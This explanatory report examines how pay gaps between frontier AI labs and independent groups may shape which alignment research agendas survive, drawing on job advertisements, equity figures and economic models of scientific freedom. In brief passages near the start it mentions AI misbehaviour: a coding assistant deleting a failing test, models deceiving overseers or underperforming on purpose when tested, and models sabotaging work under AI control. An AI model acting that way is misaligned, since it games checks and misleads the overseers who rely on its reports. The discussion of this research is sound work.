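# How pay gaps between AI labs and independent groups shape which alignment research survives

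## What is an alignment agenda, and how could pay decide whether it survives?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as how far a system tends to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Whose intentions count varies from case to case, and they may be those of the developers, the users, one community or the wider public. The definition separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has plenty of ability but misuses it.

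Some alignment researchers work at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and others work at independent organisations, which generally pay far less. The worry is that higher pay draws researchers towards work that companies find useful, so that this work grows and other lines of research shrink. No known study traces the whole process from a pay offer to its effect on a line of research, so the available evidence covers only separate parts of it.

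An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with its own problem, methods and people. Arb Research, a firm that maps technical AI safety every year, sorted the public work of December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 agendas, based on similar methods, similar aims, or a common circle of leaders and collaborators. One paper can belong to several agendas. Agendas range from a tight programme, such as Anthropic's work on circuits (the internal components that carry out a model's computations), to the "enormous, leaderless" work of tuning models to produce acceptable outputs. Arb also redraws its categories each year, so an agenda's name can disappear from the map while the same people continue the same work.

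### The main families of agendas

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model. Some reverse-engineer the components that carry out a computation, hoping to predict how the model will act in new situations. Others use simpler tools, such as probes that detect a concept in the model's internal activity, to look for hidden goals or lies.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it knows enough to help someone build a biological weapon, or how long a task it can finish alone. Behaviour evaluations test what it tends to do, including whether it deceives its overseers or underperforms on purpose when it detects that it is being tested.

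Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise models when their work becomes too difficult for people to check. One approach uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Another has models debate each other, on the assumption that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.

Developers who train a model for good character try to give it lasting dispositions, such as honesty, and to prevent others, such as flattery. They often write the values down first, in a document called a constitution or model specification, and then train the model to follow it.

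Agent foundations is the most theoretical family of alignment agendas. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to ask what an agent is, what it would mean for one to be aligned, and whether it would stay aligned after modifying itself. Most of this work needs little computing power and no access to a company's models, and it rarely produces anything a company could put in a product.

### Who employs the researchers

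A "lab" usually means a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. Labs get their money from customers and investors, or in DeepMind's case from its parent, Alphabet. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total it had raised at $141 billion. Its stockholders expect a return, although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), requires it to balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

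Independent groups study alignment but don't build frontier models. Many are nonprofits that rely on donations. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build safer AI away from commercial pressure, and it began with $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Fortune (2025). Governments can quickly change the scale of such a group. Bengio (2026) announced in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

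University teams draw on their institutions' budgets and on grants. Public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, spend taxpayers' money on their own staff and on outsiders' projects. Small research firms rely on contracts, grants and investment. These sources overlap, so a researcher can work outside a company and still depend on its money. For research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, Arb Research lists Microsoft and Google as funders, along with Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, and the British and Canadian public institutes.

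The pay gap is the difference in total pay (salary, bonus and equity) between comparable people at a lab and an independent group. Equity is a stake in the employer, which may be shares or options, and options give the holder the right to buy shares later at a price set now. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, someone with options to buy 10,000 shares at $10 each would have been $730,000 ahead. If the shares had been worth $8, there would have been no reason to use the options.

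Equity differs from salary in two ways. Employees usually receive it in stages over several years (it "vests"), and those who leave early lose the part that hasn't vested. It can also be hard to turn into cash. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that after the listing, many Anthropic employees still had to wait until the following spring to sell or give away most of their shares. The sums can still be enormous, as the headline *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) suggests. Early hires pull that average up, though, and new recruits should not expect similar gains. Charities, universities and government institutes have no shares to offer. Small firms do, but their staff may never find a buyer.

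### What counts as survival

An agenda survives if, over several years, it keeps or gains researchers, money, publications and successors (younger people who go on to lead their own work on it). Adoption by others is another sign of survival.

These measures can give very different rankings. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in labs, work on tuning models' outputs, which it calls iterative alignment. Yet the review lists only 18 outputs under its pre-training and post-training branches, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a single technique within interpretability. Neither list is complete, but counting papers alone would rank a heavily staffed agenda well below a much narrower one. Paper counts are more useful for comparing agendas within a family. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the same project's website, lists 34 papers on capability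 evaluations and 13 on models' ability to act autonomously, and repeating that count in later years would give some indication of how the research is shifting. Money is harder to track because Arb does not collate funding figures.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it, and labs then took it up. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, describes this as the latest example of a general pattern in which most promising agendas start outside the labs and move in once they show promise. That is one informed person's impression, without a count behind it. By most measures control is thriving, but if the pattern is real, a decline in independent groups would do more damage than a headcount suggests, because it would reduce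 the supply of new agendas as well as the upkeep of old ones.

Whether an agenda has survived also depends on whether its size is measured in absolute terms or relative to the field. Arb estimates that the field grows about 20 percent a year. At that rate, if an agenda starts with ten people in a field of 100 and stays at ten, its share falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent in five years. Some people would call that survival and others decline, so anyone making a claim about pay should specify which they mean. Arb keeps a "Graveyard" of agendas it knows to be inactive, but that list doesn't capture agendas that are still active and losing share.

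### The claim in four links

The argument that pay selects research runs as follows.

1. Labs pay more than independent groups for comparable people.
2. The difference moves people, so that some work at labs who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.
3. Moving changes what they study.
4. Enough such moves change which agendas last.

All four have to be true, and each needs its own evidence. It helps to know in advance what would disprove each one.

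The easiest claim to check is that labs pay more. The best evidence would come from researchers who had offers from both a lab and an independent group. If total pay were equal, with equity valued at what the holder could realistically sell it for, the argument would fail.

The claim that pay moves people would be wrong if the size of the gap did not affect which offer such researchers took, or if a sharp rise in lab pay did not change the flow of people. Single cases cannot settle this. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) attributes the move to a belief that outsiders must be able to check what the companies are doing. This case shows that pay does not keep everyone at the labs, but estimating how many people it does keep would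 require larger samples.

According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, far more people want places on lab safety teams than the labs can hire. If that is right, the number of openings determines how many people move to labs, and better pay mainly changes which people the labs get. An independent group could lose its strongest candidates every year while the total number of people moving stayed the same, so a test that only counted moves would miss the loss.

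To test whether moving changes what people study, one would compare movers' topics before and after with those of similar researchers who stayed put. If both groups' topics changed in the same way, the move had no effect. There are reasons to expect a difference. The same future lab employee warns that recruits, unless senior or unusually free, should expect mostly to speed up an existing agenda. Bengio argues that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, though Bengio was recruiting for a rival employer at the time. But Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers work on whatever they are going to work on and that is that. An executive's remark is weak evidence, but it describes a real possibility. People may also join a lab because it already does the work they want to do, in which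 case the move changes their employer but little about their research.

Agendas that lose people to labs could easily last as long as those that don't, because newcomers fill gaps. In that case, pay would affect where people work but not which agendas survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agenda has 50 people, all outside the labs. Higher pay draws away ten who would otherwise have stayed. Five of them continue the same work at the labs, five change subject, and newcomers replace three of those five. The agenda has lost two people, or 4 percent, which is a small effect even though pay did cause people to leave the subject. The effect would be larger if the two who weren't replaced were the ones who trained everybody else.

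### What else could decide it

Even a clear pattern of people leaving and agendas fading would not convict pay, because other causes could leave the same traces.

A researcher might take a lab job for its computing power and access to models, even with no increase in pay. Labs have the many specialised chips that large experiments need and the unreleased models that some research questions require. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists greater access to frontier models as a major benefit for many kinds of safety research, and notes that interpretability seemed to be moving towards heavier use of computing power.

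Agent foundations research offers a way to tell whether pay or equipment draws researchers to labs. Its researchers have little use for a lab's chips or unreleased models, but higher pay could still attract them. If theorists accept lab offers about as often as interpretability researchers do, pay is a better explanation than equipment. If they mostly decline, pay looks like a weaker explanation. The comparison has to use the share of offers accepted rather than the number of departures, because labs may make fewer offers to theorists.

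Grant decisions can also end an agenda. Arb Research's review names Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the review, among the funders of several quite different agendas. When a large funder withdraws, people who didn't want to leave must find other work, and some will find it at a lab. In a table of job moves, this would look like poaching. But if the grant ended before anyone resigned, the funder's decision is the more likely cause.

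Finally, an agenda may grow or shrink because of its own results. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. Arb marked work on it as a new agenda, and the review already lists 17 outputs, growth that can be explained without salaries. When a method stops producing results, researchers have reason to drop it wherever they work, so the number working on it should fall inside and outside the labs at roughly the same time. If pay is responsible, independent groups should lose researchers while lab teams working on the same problem hold steady or grow.

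## How large is the pay gap for alignment researchers?

Labs pay alignment researchers more than nearly any other employer does, but the size of the gap depends on the other employer and on whether the comparison includes equity. A few nonprofits now advertise base salaries as high as the labs', while universities and public institutes pay far less.

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on base salary, but they are much less useful for total pay because the labs promise equity without giving an amount.

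The lab jobs vary in seniority and in how close they are to products. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is on a team that studies topics including scalable oversight and AI control. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* involves designing experiments and ways for people to supervise models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* are both in its Safety Systems group, and the second is open to people who have never worked on safety. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. Its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* is for someone who can take safety training from research into Gemini models.

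Outside the labs, METR gave its pay in the job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists vacancies at Redwood on its page *Redwood Research*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, advertised a job as *Research Engineer*. Among British public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on a team that works on keeping tests and monitoring of models reliable, and the Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent research post on language models. MATS, an educational nonprofit, runs ten-week research fellowships in alignment and related fields.

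| Employer and job | Date | Base salary per year | On top of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, alignment | Undated | $295,000–$500,000 | Equity, bonus for eligible staff |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity, bonus for eligible staff |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
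| Google DeepMind, research engineer | July 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | Undated | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity |
| Redwood researchers, listed by 80,000 Hours | 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | No equity |
| METR, research | 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | Retirement contributions, no equity |
| Center for AI Safety, research engineer | Undated, closed | $140,000–$200,000 | No equity |
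| UK AISI, model transparency | June 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 expected, including allowance | Pension, no equity |
| Alan Turing Institute, language models | 2026 | £96,000–£115,000 | No equity |
| MATS fellow | Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month for ten weeks | Housing, meals, travel, computing budget |

### Base salaries

The bottom of METR's advertised salary range is $45,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's range for alignment research, and the top is $50,000 below. The midpoints differ by about 12 percent. METR is also open to paying exceptional researchers well above its range. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and the advertised ranges mostly support that claim.

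METR pays a higher base salary than Google DeepMind. A DeepMind research engineer at the top of the pay range, with the full target bonus, would get about $291,000 before equity, while the middle of METR's range is $350,000. Some of that gap reflects seniority, since the DeepMind job requires only three years' experience. But base pay for DeepMind's senior job stops at $365,000, which is also below the top of METR's range.

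Redwood's pay range for researchers starts at the same level as Anthropic's, and its ceiling is $350,000 above the highest base salary in any of the lab advertisements. Redwood was even offering $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT systems administrator, which is roughly the top of DeepMind's range for safety research engineers. But Redwood has few jobs, as 80,000 Hours puts its staff at ten or fewer. Its range for researchers also spans half a million dollars, so it is a poor guide to what any one recruit would be offered.

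The top of the Center for AI Safety's salary range is $95,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's. The Center's advertisement had closed and may understate what it would pay now, but a researcher choosing between the two would face a large gap in base salary alone.

Pay differs widely even within London. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000 in February. The AI Security Institute expected to fill its model transparency post at £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. Anthropic's lowest figure is more than double the institute's highest for that job, and well above the £145,000 the institute pays at its top technical level.

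The institute's pension narrows the gap slightly. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary only, which is £44,195 at the expected level. The rest of the pay is a "technical talent allowance", which UK AISI's *Careers* describes as an ordinary part of the paycheck. The contribution is about £12,800 a year, which brings pay and pension together to roughly £98,000 to £108,000.

### What nonprofits told the tax authorities

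Tax filings show what some people were actually paid, rather than what employers advertise to new recruits. US nonprofits must disclose the pay of their officers, directors, trustees and key employees, along with their highest-paid other staff who earn more than $100,000. As part of a pay review at MATS, Ryan Kidd collected the 2019 to 2023 figures for AI safety organisations and others linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000.

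That figure isn't a typical alignment researcher's salary, because the filings mix researchers with executives and administrators and leave out many people who earn less than $100,000. Kidd thought the missing people made little difference to the yearly medians because the reported pay roughly follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high earners. If everyone's pay follows the same curve, few people earn less than $100,000, but the filings omit too many of the lower-paid staff to confirm this.

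Kidd also found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, and suspected that funding was the main reason. The 2026 advertisements fit that explanation. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), and few groups of its size have anything comparable. The difference between $178,000 in 2023 and METR's $250,000 minimum in 2026 does not show that pay rose across the sector, because the 2023 figure covers all sorts of staff at many organisations, while METR's is for researchers at one of the better-paying ones.

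### What equity adds

Total pay at the labs is much higher than the advertised salaries. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Even if every employee had a base salary of $500,000, the top of the alignment range, salaries would make up less than 40 percent of that. Most of the rest is presumably equity.

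*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates typical pay for a frontier lab researcher at roughly $1 million, using data on mid-level OpenAI researchers from Levels.fyi, a site that collects pay reports from employees. Neither estimate separates alignment researchers from everyone else. But the safety jobs also include equity, and if alignment researchers get close to the usual package, the advertisements leave out at least half of their pay.

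Individual stock grants can be large even before the shares rise in value. Fortune (2026) quoted Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as saying that research scientists receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million at a Series D startup, a private company at about its fourth major funding round. Spread over four years, that is $500,000 to $1 million a year.

The figures from Anthropic's stock market listing are far larger, but they are easy to misuse. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options before the listing, with an average purchase price of $2.91. At the listing price of $83, each option was worth about $80. People joining today can't get that deal, because the purchase price of new options is set at roughly the current share price.

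How much employees hold therefore depends heavily on when they joined. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes Andrew Benson's estimate that, if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, people hired in 2025 would hold $70 million to $95 million each and those hired in 2026 $10 million to $20 million. Smith lowers these figures by about a fifth to match the actual valuation. Cameron cites another estimate that up to 2,800 of the roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which suggests that many recent recruits hold less than Benson's figures imply.

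Both estimates measure what people ended up with. Explaining why someone chose a lab requires knowing what they expected to earn when they accepted the offer. The equity a researcher gave up by turning Anthropic down in 2023 later became worth a fortune, but at the time it was a risky stake in a young company. Using its later value would exaggerate the pay gap that researchers faced then. It would also exaggerate the gap for someone deciding now, unless the shares rise as fast as they did before.

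### A four-year example

Suppose a nonprofit offers a researcher $400,000 a year in cash, or $1.6 million over four years. A lab offers $300,000 a year in cash plus shares worth $1 million on the first day, a quarter of which vest each year. These numbers are invented, and the share grant is conservative compared with Tully's range. The example ignores tax, bonuses and pensions, and assumes that any change in the share price happens before the first shares vest.

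| Share price after the grant | Lab total over four years | Compared with the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $3.2 million | $1.6 million more |
| Stays flat | $2.2 million | $600,000 more |
| Falls 60% | $1.6 million | Equal |
| Falls 80% | $1.4 million | $200,000 less |

The nonprofit's base salary is a third higher, but its total pay is lower unless the lab's shares fall by more than 60 percent. The chance to sell shares before a fall also helps the lab recruit. If the shares fall 80 percent only after two years, and the researcher has already sold the first half of them at the original price, the lab job pays $1.8 million.

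Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of informed people how likely frontier labs were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had put it at 10 percent, which this person thought was, if anything, too low. These are casual guesses, but the example doesn't need a precise number. Suppose the price either stays flat or immediately falls by 80 percent. With a 25 percent chance of the fall, the lab offer is worth $2 million on average. The two offers would be equal if the chance were 75 percent.

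Risk matters as well as the average payoff. Someone with a mortgage might prefer a guaranteed $1.6 million to a gamble with a higher expected value. Limits on selling, like those Pollard described at Anthropic, can also leave employees holding shares while the price falls. The company's valuation fell from $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to $1.175 trillion after the next day.

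The type of equity also matters. Options to buy $1 million worth of shares at today's price, unlike the shares themselves, would be worthless if the price stayed flat. The lab job would then pay $1.2 million, $400,000 less than the nonprofit. If the price doubled, it would pay $2.2 million. Labs can offset this by granting more options, so a candidate needs to know the number of options and their purchase price as well as their stated value.

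According to the headline of *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. In the example, that would leave them $400,000 worse off than if they had taken the nonprofit job.

The nonprofit's cash salary also carries some risk. Some of the big donors to AI safety have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash bad enough to make the lab offer look worse could also leave the nonprofit unable to pay four years of salary.

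### Why pay at the top is so steep

News reports about AI pay tend to feature the largest offers, such as the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly used to recruit OpenAI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that these star researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than 30 times as much as a typical lab colleague.

Epoch AI argues that researchers who earn 30 times as much as others could be much less than 30 times better at research, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work reaches a very large market and a greater number of slightly weaker people are a poor substitute for the best. A hit singer meets both conditions, but a plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more.

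AI research meets the first condition because a few underlying models serve almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one improvement reaches them all. It meets the second because computing power is scarce. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they tend to find the same two insights, so the lab will pay heavily for someone who can find the third.

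Competition raises pay further. If companies believe they are racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars, even a small improvement in their chances can justify an enormous offer. Top researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality, so it can't say how much of the pay gap comes from each cause.

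The argument applies to the few people whose judgement could improve a company's main models, which excludes most safety recruits. The highest base salary in the labs' safety advertisements is $500,000. Equity raises total pay well beyond that, but nothing suggests that an ordinary alignment hire gets an opening offer of $100 million or more.

The effect could still reach some alignment work. A better method for training safe behaviour can go into every copy of a model, as a better method for training it to code can, but a theorem about what it means to be an agent usually can't. By Epoch AI's reasoning, a lab would therefore have more reason to bid for an outstanding specialist in safety training than for an equally good theorist. The job advertisements are too few and too mixed in seniority to test this. For example, OpenAI's agent safety role starts $85,000 above its general alignment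 role, but the company may want someone more experienced.

### The gap with universities

The widest gap is between labs and universities. Epoch AI estimates postdoctoral pay at about $50,000 a year, based on data from the US National Science Foundation. The bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco pay range is seven times that amount, and Epoch AI's figure for total pay at a frontier lab is 20 times that amount.

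Some of the difference reflects experience, since a postdoc recently finished a PhD and many lab researchers have worked in industry for years. The comparison is still useful, because a strong postdoc could plausibly apply for alignment jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI looks for a PhD or equivalent research experience in its general alignment role, and Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or the equivalent.

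Professors earn more than postdocs, so the gap between their base salary and a lab's is smaller, but the equity gap remains. Those with tenure also have job security that neither labs nor small nonprofits can match.

Even training programmes can pay more than a postdoc. A MATS fellow receives $5,000 a month, a rate of $60,000 a year, plus housing and meals. The fellowship lasts only ten weeks, so it can't replace a job, but someone returning from it to a university post could face a pay cut.

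Pay varies widely among independent groups, as well as between them and the labs. A postdoc who joined METR, a nonprofit, at the bottom of its range would earn five times as much in base salary. At the best-funded nonprofits, base salaries are slightly below those at labs or even higher, and equity accounts for most of the remaining gap. Less wealthy nonprofits and public institutes trail the labs in both base salary and equity. If pay determines where alignment researchers go, universities should lose people to well-funded nonprofits as well as to labs, and those nonprofits should lose fewer people when lab shares look like a poor investment.

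## By what mechanisms could higher pay change what gets studied?

Workers will often accept lower pay for a job with other features they value. Economists call the pay they give up a compensating differential. For scientists, the valued feature is often the freedom to choose their topics and publish the results. If lab jobs offer less of that freedom, part of the pay gap makes up for its loss, and only the rest gives researchers an incentive to leave independent groups.

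### What scientists will give up for freedom

Ordinary salary data hide this trade-off because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing job offers made to the same person.

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre. The main sample had only 66 people and 164 job offers, according to Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (2015). The survey covered starting salaries and whether employers let researchers publish, rewarded them for publishing, and let them continue their postdoctoral projects.

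When Stern compared all the offers together, the jobs with more scientific freedom seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Among offers to the same person, the jobs with more freedom paid about 20 percent less. The pattern was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so low university pay doesn't explain it.

Scientists may value the freedom at more than 20 percent of their salary. Companies that encourage open science may also get better research and share some of the gain with their staff, which would make the discount look smaller than it is. But Williams points out that some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay to earn more later, rather than for the freedom itself, because a publication record helps with the next job application.

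Pay gaps in alignment are much larger than 20 percent. Taking 20 percent off the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco salary range leaves $280,000, while a US postdoc earns about $50,000. A researcher willing to give up only 20 percent of their pay, like Stern's typical biologist, would take the lab job.

But some researchers care about freedom far more than that. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, point out that Stern's method covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Suppose some scientists would move to a company for 25 percent more pay and others wouldn't move for any sum. The job offers would show a 25 percent premium, but the data would leave out the scientists who cared most about freedom.

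Surveys confirm that younger scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, and others seemed to see publishing as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) found the same spread among more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs, over a third would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would hardly give it up at any price.

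Candidates who rated their own ability highest, and those at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing than other candidates did. They also cost more to hire when the job allowed publishing. A lab that wants the strongest researchers therefore has reason to offer both high pay and some freedom to publish.

The people who choose companies also differ from those who stay in universities. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 PhD students and found that those who preferred industry cared less about independence and peer recognition. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to a finished product. Many of them might have chosen applied topics wherever they worked.

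These studies are an imperfect guide to alignment research. They mostly cover publishing, and a lab may let its staff publish but still choose their topics. They also measure what people say or are offered early in their careers, and older researchers who run their own groups may answer differently.

### Why early ideas suit universities

Aghion and colleagues modeled research as a trade-off between pay and freedom. An idea must pass through several stages to become a product, and it earns nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage, scientists can take a practical approach that moves the idea forward or an alternative they may find more interesting. They learn which they prefer only after seeing the problem.

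A university lets scientists choose their approach, while a company makes them take the practical one. The company can't credibly promise them that freedom, because it can always buy equipment that suits only the work it wants. Scientists know this before they accept the job, so they ask for more money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists will work for $50,000 a year if they can choose their approach. Doing the work they like less is as bad for them as losing $200,000, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will like the practical approach less. A company that requires the practical approach then has to pay $50,000 plus half of $200,000, or $150,000. Its scientist has a 10 percent chance of completing the stage, compared with 5 percent for a university scientist, who takes the practical approach only half the time.

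| Value of completing the stage | Company's expected gain after pay | University's expected gain after pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $850,000 | $450,000 |
| $2 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $1.2 million | –$30,000 | $10,000 |

In general, the company does better when *pV* is greater than *z*, where *p* is the chance that the practical approach works, *V* is the value of success, and *z* is the cost to scientists of doing the work they like less. In the example, this happens when success is worth more than $2 million. If success is worth less than $1.5 million, the company would lose money, but the university can still afford the work down to $1 million.

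Early stages are worth less because later ones may fail. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten stages. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first is worth about $10 million. In their model, early work therefore belongs in universities and later work in companies, and the reverse order is never best.

If a company takes over an idea too soon, it hires too few people because each one costs so much. In one example, an idea has eight stages and does best if universities handle the first three, which gives it a 7.8 percent chance of becoming a product. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that university scientists cost nothing, but the effect doesn't depend on that assumption.

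A company may also ignore promising alternative lines of research. Suppose an idea could lead to a product in two stages or to something more fundamental in five. At company wages the longer project may lose money, even if it would be the better investment at university wages, in which case the company would put everyone on the shorter one. University scientists would probably make some progress on both. In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms in which only one changed its core business, though they admit that this is not a sharp test.

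In alignment, the model would place safety training in labs and agent foundations in universities. It can also explain why labs pay for some basic research, because a company should take over research earlier when the final prize is larger. If a lab expects a trillion-dollar prize, a research step that raises its chance of winning by 1 in 100,000 is worth $10 million. Long-range interpretability research could be worth funding on that basis.

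The model is less useful for alignment work that mainly benefits the public. In the model, research leads to a marketable product, so it becomes more attractive to a company as it nears completion. A method for proving that a popular AI model is unsafe could earn its developer nothing even when nearly finished, so a lab might not work on it at any stage.

The model also assumes an unlimited supply of scientists, so high company pay never leaves universities short of researchers. Research suffers in the model because companies own ideas and hire too few people to develop them. Much alignment research is public, so a lab that hires the people who started a public research agenda can't stop others from continuing it. High pay can shrink such an agenda only if the number of suitable people is limited.

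### A worked example of sorting

Sorting happens when different kinds of researchers choose different employers. Suppose 100 researchers work on an agenda that no lab wants, and each has a lab offer that would require changing subject. Some would turn down almost any raise to stay, and others would leave for a few thousand dollars more.

Suppose the yearly sum they would give up to stay is exponentially distributed with a mean of $150,000. In this distribution small sums are the most common and a few people would give up a great deal. Half the researchers would give up less than about $104,000. The share who stay when the pay gap is *g* dollars is

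share who stay = e^(–*g*/150,000)

At a gap of $100,000, about 51 percent of them stay, and at $300,000 about 14 percent do. No survey of alignment researchers supports the $150,000 figure or the shape of the curve, so the example only shows which assumptions matter.

The shape of the curve matters a good deal. Suppose, borrowing loosely from Sauermann and Roach's results, that a third of the researchers would leave for any raise, a sixth would never leave, and the remaining half follow the original curve. Then 42 percent stay when the gap is $100,000, and 23 percent stay when it is $300,000. Even a tiny gap loses a third of the researchers, but widening it further drives out fewer than the original curve would predict.

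The original assumptions seem too pessimistic when compared with real pay. Typical total pay at a frontier lab is about $650,000 above the middle of METR's salary range. Under them, a gap that large would leave about 1 percent of people at METR. Yet METR has researchers, including Joe Benton, who left Anthropic to work there. Either they value the work at far more than $150,000 a year, or most of them couldn't get typical lab pay.

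Few alignment researchers have a standing offer from a lab. If only 20 of the 100 did, the $300,000 gap would remove about 17 people instead of 86.

#### When others are waiting for the jobs

The effect also depends on how many qualified people want each post. The table assumes that independent groups can fund 100 posts, that every qualified person has a lab offer, and that the original curve applies.

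| People qualified for the agenda | Pay gap | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | 51 |
| 100 | $300,000 | 14 |
| 300 | $100,000 | 100 |
| 300 | $300,000 | 41 |
| 1,000 | $300,000 | 100 |

With 300 qualified people, the number of researchers doesn't start to fall until the pay gap reaches about $165,000. Below that, someone is always available to take an empty post.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that jobs can be scarcer than people to fill them. Williams describes a study by Borjas and Doran of the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1992, many of them to the United States. American mathematicians in the fields where the newcomers were strongest later published less, and unemployment among new PhDs rose sharply. If newcomers can crowd people out of a field, departures should make room for others.

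When independent groups have more applicants than jobs, a pay gap can lower the quality of the researchers they hire even if they still fill every job. With no pay gap, the groups could choose the best 100 of 300 people. A $100,000 gap would leave 154 people willing to take those jobs, and some of the best would be gone.

#### When the gap grows with ability

The loss of quality is much worse if labs offer more to stronger researchers. Suppose 30 of the 300 are senior and could earn $500,000 more at a lab, while the other 270 could earn $100,000 more. About 139 of the junior researchers would stay, more than enough to fill the posts, but only one of the senior researchers would, so the agenda would lose nearly all its leaders with no change in headcount.

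Sauermann and Roach found that more able scientists would give up more pay to publish, which suggests that higher salaries wouldn't draw all of them away. If the senior researchers would give up an average of $300,000 a year, twice as much as the others, about six of the 30 would stay.

#### When the lab offers the same topic

If the lab wants the agenda and lets recruits continue it, researchers who care only about their subject would move to the lab for a small raise. The independent groups could then lose all their researchers without anyone giving up the agenda. People who also value publishing freely or being able to criticise the labs would still have a reason to stay outside.

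This agenda would survive by most measures, but it would depend on a few companies. If they cancelled the work, there might be no independent group left to continue it.

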